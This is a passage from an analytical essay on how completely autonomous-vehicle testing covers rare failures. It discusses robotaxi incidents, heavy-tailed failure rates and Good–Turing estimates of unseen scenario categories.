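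The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 is also hard to classify because accounts of it differ. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they couldn't operate without working traffic signals. Waymo said at the time that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, and that the outage produced more requests than the staff could answer quickly. In eWeek's account, the cars mishandled a familiar situation, whereas in Waymo's, each car could handle a dark signal and the untested factor was how many cars needed help at once. Waymo's explanation is more specific, but Waymo also has the most to gain from it.

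In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the history it needed to predict her path. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board said the probable cause was that the safety driver was looking at a phone instead of watching the road.

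This is the strongest case of an unlisted factor, because investigators had access to the design. It is also embarrassing, since any driver could have named the factor missing from the company's list.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed this sequence in a January 2024 report for Cruise, which recalled 950 vehicles. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally reasonable, and the failure seems to have been doing so with a person under the car. Many simulated tests could not have revealed this failure, however wide their parameter ranges. If a test scores the miss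 distance and ends at the first contact, nothing the car does afterwards affects the result.

### Hindsight and missing records

Most of these failures seem to involve known factors that were never combined or scenarios that were mishandled, but hindsight makes that classification more likely. Once the outcome is known, almost any failure can be broken down into familiar parts. Even the sheet of ice can be described as "an object on the road" combined with "winter" and "a car ahead", and with enough redescription any factor can be counted as already listed.

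One protection is to use only lists that existed before the event. The ISO 34504 tags for road-works crews and people directing traffic date from 2024, two years before the November recalls, so those factors were already known. But the tags did not include "person directing traffic who disappears behind a truck". The useful question for a test team is whether the parameters and simulator it already had could have produced the case. Outsiders can answer that with some confidence for the Uber crash but only tentatively for the Waymo recalls.

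Hindsight also makes a failure seem easier to prevent than it was. A flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit is an obvious test once a car has driven into one. Beforehand, it was one of thousands of combinations that engineers could have spent limited simulation time on, and most of them would have caused no trouble.

The records are a biased sample. If a company finds a failure in simulation and fixes it before release, no public report follows, so the records omit the cases that testing handles well. They also omit the failures of systems that never reached the road. All five recalls come from one company with thousands of driverless cars, and a smaller operator could have worse software but drive too few miles to reveal it.

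Some failures are also much easier to record than others. The Austin bus that a Waymo car passed on 12 January had cameras on its stop arms to film such violations, and school officials counted the cases. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason for its first investigation. But if a car brakes a little late because of something its developers never considered, and nothing happens, the event may leave no trace, or an engineer may file it under an existing category. The small number of unlisted factors in the records is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

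A collision also isn't always a failure. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, according to the company. NHTSA (2026) notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. All of these features are standard in test scenarios. Investigators have to establish whether the car should have been driving more slowly there. If no reasonable speed would have prevented the collision, the case belongs to none of the three types.

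### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's own overall safety figures are much better than this list of incidents suggests. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

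A crash rate from public roads has a great advantage over a simulated campaign because every real mile includes the actual friction, weather, lens dirt and human behaviour, along with whatever nobody has thought of. If serious crashes are 95% rarer over enough miles, unlisted factors, together with everything else, caused few serious crashes in that period. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an average human driver for an ordinary trip should give this a lot of weight.

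But a fleet with a low average crash rate can still be much worse than human drivers in some situations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that human drivers have a crash rate of 1 everywhere. The fleet has a rate of 0.04 on 99.9% of its miles and 10 on the remaining 0.1%, say in construction zones. Its overall rate is 0.999 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.05. The company can truthfully report 95% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though its cars crash ten times as often as they do in construction zones.

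The rate also omits dangerous behaviour that happens to end well. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus defect. If one in 1,000 such passes injured a child, again a made-up figure, the 24 violations in Austin would have caused 0.024 injuries on average. The defect would almost certainly not have shown up in the crash statistics, even though no regulator would accept the behaviour. Comparing the cars with human drivers doesn't settle whether the behaviour is acceptable either. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident, and Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally but still decided on the first recall.

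A comparison with human drivers also holds only for the roads and software it was based on. When Waymo takes its cars off freeways or keeps them away from flood-prone roads, the human benchmark has to exclude the same driving, or the fleet will appear to improve by avoiding difficult conditions. When Waymo updates the software, the average still includes miles driven on older versions. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus defect into a fleet that already had a good record, and the defect could not have shown up in any of the miles driven before that release.

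## Do new kinds of failure run out?

Waymo answered each of its recalls with a repair or a restriction. If a driving system can fail in only a limited number of ways, a company that keeps driving and fixing the failures it finds will eventually deal with most of them. If the system can fail in a great many ways, each very rare, the company can do this for decades and barely improve safety. Early test results look the same in both cases.

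### The same failure rate from 100 causes or 100,000

*Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk (Koopman, 2018), gives two examples in which a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average and its developers test it for a billion miles.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
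| Frequency of all kinds together | Once per million miles | Once per million miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Frequency after fixing every kind seen | Close to zero | Once per 1.01 million miles |

With 100 kinds of failure, the chance that a particular one stays undetected for the whole billion miles is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 kinds, it is e⁻⁰·⁰¹, or 99%. In the second case, the team has fixed almost 1,000 kinds by the end and has about 99,000 left. Halving its failure rate would take 69 billion miles.

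For the first few million miles, neither team can tell which situation it is in. After 100 million miles, the team facing 100 kinds has removed about 63% of them and drives 2.7 million miles between surprises, while the other team still meets one every million miles.

The example with 100,000 kinds has a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event are each rare but together are too risky to ignore. In his later essay on edge cases, Koopman compares this to the US Powerball lottery, where the odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably not see a grand-prize win, even though it is the outcome that matters most.

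Koopman left open in 2018 whether real traffic is heavy-tailed. His slide applying the idea to the real world reads "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he wrote that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them.

### Unequal rates and failed fixes

The arithmetic relies on three assumptions, none of which is quite true: that the kinds of surprise occur independently, that they are all equally common, and that every fix works.

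Unequal rates can make early progress misleading. Suppose half of the risk comes from 50 kinds of failure that each occur once per 100 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion. The first billion test miles remove nearly all of the common kinds, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million to about 2.02 million miles. The second billion raises it only to 2.04 million, far less than a team would expect if it extrapolated from the first billion.

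Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, drop the assumption of equal rates altogether. Their theory concerns software faults in general. A fault that causes failures at rate λ survives testing of length T with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is λe^(−λT). Common faults contribute little because testing finds them, and extremely rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst case is a fault with λ = 1/T, which contributes 1/(eT). For N faults, the expected failure rate after testing is therefore at most

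N / (eT),

whatever the individual rates are.

With 100 faults and a billion miles of testing, the formula guarantees an average of at least 27 million miles between failures. With 100,000 faults it guarantees only 27,000 miles, which is useless for a vehicle that managed a million before testing began. To guarantee 100 million miles with 100,000 faults, the team would have to test for 3.7 trillion miles. Drivers in the United States cover nearly 3 trillion miles a year in total (Liu and Feng, 2022, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*). The formula also requires N, the number of faults, which nobody knows for a driving system.

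If some fixes fail, so that each fault causes d failures before developers remove it, the bound rises to dN/(eT). The theory does not account for updates that add faults, as a Waymo update did in August 2025.

Dependence between kinds can make surprises cluster. A snowstorm can bring dozens at once, followed by months without any. The average over all roads and seasons stays the same, but a billion miles in a dry city could contain none of the snow-related kinds, even those that are common elsewhere.

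### What has anyone measured?

Choosing between Koopman's examples requires knowing how many distinct failures a driving system has and how often each occurs. No company appears to have published these figures. Several measurements come close, and researchers often describe them all as a "long tail".

The most direct comparison is with ordinary software. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) presents evidence that the failure rates of software faults roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. For IBM and Stratus operating systems, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm was about 3, so among the middle two-thirds of faults, the highest failure rate is about 400 times the lowest. Bishop and Bloomfield explain that a faulty line deep inside a program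 runs only if a long series of decisions goes a particular way, and that multiplying many probabilities together produces this distribution. Rare traffic situations also need several conditions to coincide, so a similar spread is plausible on the road, but this is only an analogy.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual situations such as construction zones, cut-ins and furniture on the road. Their automated search selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of all the driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000. Koopman's surprises are about 300 times rarer, so most of these miles can't have been surprises in that sense. The figure doesn't show how many kinds of situation there were. Xu and colleagues sort them into eleven groups, including "Others".

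Some definitions are much looser. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset of 1,000 nine-second long-tail scenarios. Apart from deliberately chosen cases such as accidents and road closures, the paper counts a type of scenario as long-tail if it is not among the common types that make up 80% of an older dataset. Night driving qualifies because 88% of the scenarios took place by day, even though a developer is unlikely to overlook it.

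Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured the shape of a tail directly. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration, with a standard deviation, and recorded how far real vehicles departed from the prediction. Data from human-driven and automated vehicles on three continents fitted the formula

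P(deviation > s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

closely, with an average R² of about 0.97. Here s is in standard deviations, and a and k (which is negative) are fitted constants. A normal distribution underestimated deviations of more than five standard deviations by a factor of about 70,000 on average.

This is a useful warning for anyone who simulates traffic with normally distributed driver behaviour, because the simulation will contain too few extreme manoeuvres. But with the constants fitted to the Waymo data, a five-standard-deviation event has a probability of about 3%, so few of these events can have been near-crashes. The probability cannot exceed 4% for any quantity whose standard deviation is correct. A result so close to that limit suggests that the network may have underestimated the ordinary variation, which would exaggerate the tail. Even a perfectly measured curve would describe only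 how extreme one type of behaviour becomes, whereas Koopman's argument depends on how many types of failure exist.

### An endless list and a changing one

Lacking data, some engineers argue from the nature of the task. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues, all at the automotive supplier Bosch, say that developers can't completely specify a system's purpose, the context in which it operates or the system as built.

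The purpose rests on expectations that people can state for a particular situation but can't state in advance for every situation. The context has infinitely many characteristics and interactions. The realization's behavior emerges from how its parts interact, so its developers can't predict everything it will do. The purpose, context and realization also each depend on the other two. For example, metal structures beside the road may matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation probably doesn't unless the car has a sensor that responds to it. A list of the factors relevant to one car can therefore be incomplete for another on the same road.

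Poddey and colleagues warn that tests can leave out the same conditions as the design. If a team assumes a dry road when it designs the braking and again when it writes the tests, the results will support a false belief. They consider this worse than having no evidence. More detailed work later doesn't correct the omission, because each step of development starts from the simplified description the previous step produced. The team has to go back to the step where it left out the road surface.

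Their argument contains two separate claims, that the list of relevant factors is endless and that it changes over time. An endless list isn't necessarily dangerous. If one kind of surprise accounts for half of all occurrences, another for a quarter, another for an eighth, and so on forever, then fixing the twenty most common kinds would remove all but about a millionth of the risk, even though infinitely many kinds would remain. Koopman's list of 100,000 kinds is finite, yet a billion miles of testing barely reduces the risk. The remaining risk depends on how quickly the frequencies fall, which the open-context argument doesn't establish. Many of the world's infinitely many details also make no difference to a car.

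Changing conditions are a problem even when the list is short, because Bishop and Bloomfield's bound and every other projection from past miles assume stable conditions. But a company that keeps monitoring its fleet may be able to cope. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, ten new kinds of surprise appear each year, and engineers fix each kind after its first occurrence. In the long run, the fleet has ten surprises a year, or one per 10 million miles, however common each kind is, because each occurs only once. A fleet ten times as large would drive 100 million miles between surprises. The calculation works only if new kinds show up reasonably soon, and the smaller fleet would need about 1,000 years to encounter something that occurs once per 100 billion miles.

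Because the world changes, developers need to keep monitoring the cars for as long as they are in service, which Poddey and colleagues call ongoing validation. If the distribution of failures has a heavy tail, developers also need a way to deal with failures other than one at a time.

### Rare events in a space with many dimensions

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the difficulty is that dangerous events are rare and occur in a space with very many variables, including weather, roads and the behaviour of other people. Almost all the data a car collects therefore contains very little information about danger. They think the discussion of tails is misplaced, arguing that the shape of the distribution isn't essential and that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" without defining it.

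Liu and Feng work this out for the training of neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps and estimates the direction of each step by averaging over a batch of examples. If only a proportion ρ of the examples is safety-critical and the ordinary ones cancel out on average, the ordinary examples add noise without adding information. If we also assume that the size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether it is safety-critical, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the calculation kept only the safety-critical contributions. When one example in a million is safety-critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng expect the assumption about size to hold approximately at the start of training, when the parameters are still random.

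The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. The 2022 version describes a "dilemma zone", in which cars aren't safe enough for large-scale use but can't improve much without the data that large-scale use would provide. Several companies have since put driverless fleets on the road, so it is possible to get through that zone, at least in some cities.

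Liu and Feng are right that their result doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, but the shape determines how much finding and fixing failures improves safety. Koopman's two vehicles have equally rare surprises, yet a billion miles of testing makes one safe and leaves the other almost unchanged.

Their 2024 article proposes three remedies. Developers can collect or generate more data on rare events and train on it selectively. They can build models that generalise and reason better, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours. They can also make dangerous situations less frequent, for example with defensive driving rules or roadside sensors that see around corners.

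Accelerated testing also relies on generating rare events, and it too depends on the choice of parameters. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 starts at a gap below 6 m. A team that draws 1,000 cut-ins as they occur in traffic will probably see none of these. With importance sampling, it can draw half of its tests from the short gaps and multiply each failure there by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, to correct for the excess. This produces about 500 relevant tests and still gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. But neither set of tests contains the sheet of ice, because importance sampling only multiplies the probabilities in the model, and the ice has zero probability in the model.

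In 2018, Duchi, Tedrake and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of an accident "under a base distribution governing standard traffic behavior". *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, which Liu and Feng worked on, has the more ambitious aim of using its accelerated test to uncover unknown unsafe events. The test's variables are the positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles and the actions of the other drivers. It can therefore find new sequences of movements, but not unknown factors outside those variables.

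Such sequences may well cause most crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* warns against concentrating on exotic cases. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that of 145 crashes in San Francisco that involved automated vehicles, 135 happened on dry roads with no unusual conditions. This supports the warning, but less strongly than it appears to, because most driving there is on dry roads and exotic cases such as an officer's hand signal or a strange load don't count as unusual road conditions.

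### Handling what nobody listed

Koopman counts kinds of surprise, but a car doesn't necessarily need a separate fix for each. A model that has learned to avoid solid objects in general may steer around a sofa even if it has never seen one. If a better model handled 99% of the 100,000 kinds correctly at the first encounter, the remaining 1,000 would cause one surprise per 100 million miles. That is a hundredfold improvement, compared with the 1% improvement from a billion miles of finding and fixing surprises.

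This is the best reply to the heavy-tail argument, and progress in general-purpose models has made it stronger than it was in 2018. The evidence for driving is mixed. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports that a model can reason correctly about a rare scene and then drive differently. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) finds that fine-tuning for driving makes models forget some of the general knowledge they would need to handle an unfamiliar object. The same work combined 14 driving datasets into a collection of about a million items, which still had too few rare scenes.

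A developer can test generalisation by removing a known rare kind of situation from the training data and checking how the model handles it. This test only covers kinds that someone has already thought of. Success with sofas and escaped horses is encouraging, but it may not carry over to situations that differ from both in ways nobody has considered.

Many rare kinds could also share one safe response, such as slowing down, stopping or asking a remote assistant. The car then only needs to recognise that something is wrong. If it notices 95% of surprises and the response is safe in 95% of those, about 10% of the original risk remains, or one surprise per 10 million miles. Koopman considers remote assistance essential for robotaxis outside tightly limited conditions. For it to work, he says, the car has to know when to ask, which is hard because learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar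 situations. The assistant also has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid mistakes.

An assistant can take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, which is too slow to help with a sheet of ice that is already in the air. Only habitually keeping more distance, or an immediate reaction by the car, would help. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a fast road with traffic close behind. Because so many kinds of failure depend on the same response, a flaw in it, or a shortage of assistants, as in a power cut, affects all of them.

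The most basic reply is that safety doesn't require anyone to know every kind of failure. Koopman agrees that what matters is whether the risk from the kinds developers miss is acceptable. Poddey and colleagues think a perfect system is impossible, so they aim for one without unreasonable risk. How much a heavy tail matters then depends on how severe the failures are. Liu and Feng put the fatality rate for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. If one surprise in 100 were fatal, the vehicle with 100,000 kinds of failure would match that rate before any fixes. If one in five were fatal, its rate would be 20 times as high, and finding and fixing failures over a billion miles would hardly change that.

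Koopman doubts that the remaining risk is low enough yet for cars to manage without remote help, and expects it to take at least another decade to get there, if it happens at all. The good crash records of current fleets are evidence against a very dangerous tail of rare failures, at least on the roads those fleets already use. But a company that relies on the total risk being low needs an estimate that includes kinds of failure it has never seen.

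## Can the unseen share be estimated?

Statisticians can estimate how often events of a new kind will turn up, even though nobody has seen one yet. They need a record of past events, and someone has to sort those events into categories. The quantity they estimate is the missing mass, which is the total probability of all categories that don't appear in the record. If category c has probability p(c), then

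missing mass = Σ p(c), taken over every category c that isn't in the record.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the standard estimate of the unseen share for use in code-breaking during the Second World War. Ecologists now use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't caught.

### Categories that appear only once

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is n₁/n, where n is the number of recorded events and n₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once. Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 traffic events, and engineers sort them into categories such as "cut-in by a truck" or "animal on the road". If 50 categories contain a single event, the estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, so about one future event in 200 should belong to an unrecorded category.

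This works because each recorded event can stand in for the next one. If one event is removed from the record, the other 9,999 lack its category only if it was alone in that category. This is true of 50 of the 10,000 events, so event 10,001 should fall in an unseen category about as often.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026) prove in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* that the estimate's mean squared error is at most 5/(n − 2), whatever the number of categories and their frequencies. They also cite a sharper bound of 1/n by the statistician Robbins. For n = 10,000 events, Robbins's bound means the typical error could be as large as one percentage point, which is twice the estimate.

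The real error is usually smaller. A more detailed bound by Chatterjee and colleagues depends on the category frequencies. If we estimate these from the record, the bound is roughly (2n₁ + 12n₂)/n², where n₂ is the number of categories that appear exactly twice. With 30 such categories, the typical error is at most about 0.2 percentage points. This figure is not guaranteed, because it relies on the same record whose accuracy is in question.

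Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to provoke errors. The method uses the rare behaviours a tester has already found to infer something about the even rarer ones still hidden. Böhme tested it on six open-source programs, using more than eight months of computing time in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results, which the theory doesn't account for.

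Böhme's method estimates how much unseen behaviour the fuzzer could still reach. Applied to simulated runs from the cut-in search, it would estimate how much new behaviour further runs would reveal within the same ranges of the three parameters. To learn about omitted factors, such as the sheet of ice, a team has to count events from real roads.

### When can a team stop recording?

A team planning a recording campaign wants to know how many events it needs to record. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers someone has to buy to get every player.

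The chance that n independent events all miss a single category with frequency p is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for n random tests without a failure. For p = 0.0001, this drops below 5% at 29,956 events, close to the 30,000 given by the rule of thumb that 95% confidence takes 3/p events.

Hauer and colleagues extend this to a whole catalogue. They take the frequencies of the known categories, add a hypothetical new one with frequency p, and scale the others down so the total stays 1. A computer then draws events at random until every category has appeared, and repeats this many times. The team may stop recording once it has more events than it took to see every category in 95% of these trials.

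With p = 0.0001, a made-up motorway with 15 known categories needed 29,966 events, and one with 45 needed 30,312. A made-up city with 30 categories needed 47,876, because half of its categories were very rare. The extra 18,000 or so events only ensure that the known rare categories appear too. That seems unnecessary if the team only wants to know whether a category is missing, since it has already seen the known ones.

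The rule is also too optimistic if more than one category is hidden. If there are 100 hidden categories, each with a frequency of 0.0001, about five will still be missing after 30,000 events, and the team would need about 76,000 events for a 95% chance of seeing them all. In one example, Hauer and colleagues conclude from 50,000 events that, with 99% probability, there is no new scenario type with a frequency of 0.0001 or higher. Their calculation supports this only if there is at most one such type.

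The stopping rule doesn't account for categories rarer than p, however many there are. If 10,000 categories each have a frequency of 0.00001, they make up 10% of traffic together. After 30,000 events, 74% of these categories are still unrecorded, and they will account for 7.4% of future events. Yet the team could stop recording under the rule for p = 0.0001. The record would contain about 2,200 categories with a single event, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be 2,200/30,000, or about 7%. A team that uses the stopping rule to plan its recording should therefore calculate the missing mass at the end.

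Hauer and colleagues admit that p is hard to choose in advance. Even a category with a frequency of 0.0001 occurs ten times a day in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each encounter 100 events a day.

### Letting a network choose the categories

Hauer's team assumed the categories already existed. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a neural network to form them from drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasts three seconds and contains the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight neighbours. The network learns a fixed number of typical patterns and assigns each recording to the closest one. Roßberg and colleagues trained versions with 64, 128 and 256 patterns, though the largest used only 253. They then applied the coupon-collector rule at 95% confidence.

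| Learned categories | Events needed, p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

By this rule, the 9,841 recordings in the training data are enough for p = 0.001 with 64 categories, but with 128 categories the team would need three times as many. Dividing the same traffic into more categories creates rare ones, and the rarest determines how long the collection takes. When p is 0.00001, the hypothetical category is the rarest, so the number of learned categories hardly matters. The figures are approximate because the researchers stopped at 100,000 simulated collections, while the full calculation would have taken trillions.

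They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. A frequency of 0.001 in this sample therefore doesn't represent the same frequency on the motorway, and a developer would have to repeat the calculation with unbalanced data before using the result in a safety argument.

A bigger problem for finding unknown scenarios is that the network assigns every recording to the closest existing pattern, so nothing can count as new. The network's reconstruction error was about eleven times as large for recordings it hadn't trained on as for the training data. Some of these recordings may well have fitted their patterns badly, but each still counted as a member of a known category. Developers can use such misfits to look for new scenarios, but the completeness calculation doesn't take them into account.

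Roßberg and colleagues found that using more categories made the members of each category more alike, but they know of no reliable measure for the right number of categories. The team therefore has to choose between 64 and 128 by judgement, and with p = 0.001, whether its data are complete depends on this choice.

### How much of the domain, and how much of the data?

Other researchers start from a list and measure how much of it the data contain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two types of coverage. Type I is the share of the relevant aspects of the operational design domain that the collected scenarios include. Type II is the share of the driving data that the scenario catalogue describes.

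For Type I, engineers label each scenario with tags and choose a number n of examples they want for every tag in every scenario category. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, the coverage is

Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a tag and a category. Suppose there is one category, the cut-in, and two tags, "truck" and "car behind". If n is 10 and the data contain 25 cut-ins with a truck but only four with a car behind, the coverage is (10 + 4)/20, or 70%. The 15 surplus trucks don't make up for the missing cars.

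de Gelder and colleagues tested this on the same motorway recordings, with ten categories, 18 tags and more than 200,000 scenarios. For n = 10, the coverage was 100%. But the tags described only the type, position, relative speed and movement of other vehicles, and none concerned weather or the road surface. A data set recorded entirely on dry roads could score 100% by this list.

The simplest measure for Type II is the share of time when at least one scenario in the catalogue is occurring. The ten categories covered about 75% of the driving time. The rest matched none of them, often because no other vehicle was nearby. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised the coverage to 100%. The researchers warn that a category as general as "driving on motorway" would also raise it to 100% without capturing anything useful.

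They therefore also measure how many of the surrounding vehicles play a main part in some scenario. Every vehicle within 10 m ahead in the same lane did, but none of the categories has a main part for a vehicle two lanes away. An engineer can look at the vehicles that were left out and decide whether the catalogue needs another category.

Coverage can also be high when the recording lacks something important. For example, if the sensors missed the ice on a car's roof, the recorded cut-in still matches the catalogue perfectly. de Gelder and colleagues call such missing information a lack of completeness and leave its measurement to future work.

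Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, adapt the Type I measure to check whether a learned driving system has had enough experience of a scene. They searched about 250,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore for nine patterns, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing. A scene's coverage depends on how often its combination of patterns occurs in the training data. They label a scene "unknown" if it matches none of the nine patterns. This is better than assigning it to the closest category, because engineers can then inspect the unmatched scenes. However, an odd scene on a straight road still matches the straight-road pattern, so it is not labelled "unknown".

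### The same drives, sorted differently

Every number so far depends on the choice of categories. Splitting each category of the 10,000 recorded events by road surface, light and vehicle type could separate two cut-ins that used to share a category into "car, dry, daylight" and "motorcycle, wet, night". If the split raises the number of categories with a single event from 50 to 900, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.5% to 9%, although the recorded events are the same.

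Both figures are correct, since about one event in 200 will be new by the coarse list and about one in 11 by the fine one. An analyst can push the estimate to either extreme by changing the categories. With a single category called "driving", nothing can be new and the estimate is 0%. If the categories distinguish speeds to the nearest millimetre per second, practically every event is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. An event that is alone in its category stays alone when the category is split, so a finer division never lowers the estimate.

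Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, demonstrate the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the recordings fell into states with too few examples.

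The researchers present this as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated their reported values from observed frequencies. A state that appears three times in 1,533 recordings gets a probability of 3/1,533, and a state that never appears gets zero. The values measure how much of the existing data falls in rarely observed states and leave out the unseen share. The 14 activities, six tilt ranges and three intensity ranges combine into 252 conceivable states, of which 174 never appeared. Some of those must be physically impossible, but the calculation gives all 174 a probability of zero.

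Pal and colleagues also report that, for τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95% both for other wearable data, divided more finely, and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They take the match as a sign that the problem is general. It probably is, but the match is weak evidence, because a different choice of ranges for the sensor data would have given a different percentage.

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) analysed 113,767 segments of simulated city traffic and found that the share of scenario classes they observed depended on the classifier. With a coarse classifier based on the road layout and traffic signs, they had observed every class after 12,233 segments. With the full classifier, which also took account of other road users, weather and time of day, all the segments together contained only 26% of the classes, leaving 3,702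 unseen.

However, the 26% is a share of classes, not of traffic, and most of the unseen classes may be very rare. The full classifier found about 1,300 classes, so at most about 1,300 can have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a new segment of the same simulated traffic belongs to an unseen class is therefore at most about 1.2%. Schallau and colleagues consider it infeasible to examine the 3,702 missing classes in detail, so they look for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only five, including a stop sign in heavy traffic, few enough for an engineer to check.

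For a safety argument, a category should ideally be narrow enough that the system behaves the same way throughout it. If the car brakes correctly in dry cut-ins but not on ice, a single "cut-in" category hides the difference, and one dry example makes the whole category count as seen. But engineers can't split a category by a factor they haven't thought of or that the recording doesn't contain, so even a careful estimate leaves out some of what is unknown.

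Catch-all categories distort the estimate especially badly. If an engineer moves the 50 unique events into a group called "other", the estimate falls from 0.5% to zero, even though those were the strangest events in the record. To prevent this, a team should set its sorting rules before it looks at the data and report the estimate at several levels of detail.

### Events that aren't independent

The Good–Turing estimate and the stopping rule both assume that events are independent draws from the same traffic. If the fleet stores one record per second instead of one per event, a car that takes 20 seconds to pass a fallen tree produces 20 records in the same category. Even if the fleet encounters only one fallen tree, the category doesn't count towards n₁, so the estimate comes out far too low.

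*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how large the error can be. It considers a sequence that usually stays in its current category and occasionally jumps to a random one. If it jumps 1% of the time and there are a million equally likely categories, 10,000 records contain about 100 different categories. The unseen categories hold more than 99.9% of the probability, but the Good–Turing estimate of their share is at most 1% on average. Collecting more records doesn't fix this if the number of categories is much larger still.

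Their remedy is to also remove the records close in time to the chosen record before checking whether its category appears among the rest. The 20 records of the tree then no longer count as repeat sightings of one another. The correction makes the estimate less precise, since the mean squared error is roughly the number of steps the sequence takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, divided by n. In the example that number is around 100, so 10,000 records give about as much precision as 100 independent ones.

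In traffic, a team can avoid the simplest form of the problem by counting the tree as one event. Weather and geography are harder to deal with because they link events over weeks and whole regions. Hauer and colleagues point out that more data from the flatlands won't reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. Schallau and colleagues got their 113,767 segments from 100 simulation runs, using every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. Each run had one map, one time of day and one type of weather, so they have at most 100 independent observations for anything that depends on the weather.

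### When traffic changes

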